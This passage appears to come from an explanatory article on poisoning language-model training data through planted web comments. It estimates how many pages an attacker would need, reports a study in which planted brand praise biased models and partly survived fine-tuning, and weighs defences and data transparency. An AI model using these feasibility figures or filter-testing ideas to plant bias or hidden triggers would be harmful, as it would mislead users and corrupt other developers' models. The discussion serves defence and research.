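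0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. This sounds tiny, but the same share of a web-scale collection contains more documents than Wikipedia contributes. Earlier research found that 250 documents could be enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. At these odds, someone would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which is feasible with automated commenting.

Graf and colleagues then trained models on data that included planted praise for one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the tokens planted, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, up from 52.5%. After supervised fine-tuning without planted text, it preferred that company 54% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. Smaller models kept more of the bias. These results support the AI Futures Project's view, at least for opinions about brands. The study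 didn't plant advice on social tactics, such as blackmailing a partner, so it doesn't show whether they would fade in the same way.

One defence against planted comments is to strip comments from web pages before training, or to filter them more strictly than the articles. That would also remove ordinary people's replies to each other, including those telling a frightened woman that what is happening to her is wrong. Websites could instead require commenters to log in and limit how fast they post, which would make planting comments harder without extra filtering of the training data.

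Planted text also complicates the case for openness. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects such as Olmo reveal their sources and filters, so an attacker can test comments against those filters in advance. But open data also allowed them to measure the danger. Yang and colleagues could compare training stages only because the developers of their three models had published their recipes, and even then the pretraining data behind one of them, Tülu 3, was secret. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* says it is unclear how closely its methods match those of the leading companies, and asks the companies to share more.

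Companies could disclose a lot without helping attackers much. A developer could publish what share of its training data comes from advice forums, whether it keeps threads together, and how it handles accounts of abuse, while keeping the exact filter settings private. Stranisci and colleagues also want developers to report how often each filter flags text about different groups of people. With those figures, a helpline could check whether filtering had removed the accounts a model would need to recognise a caller's situation.
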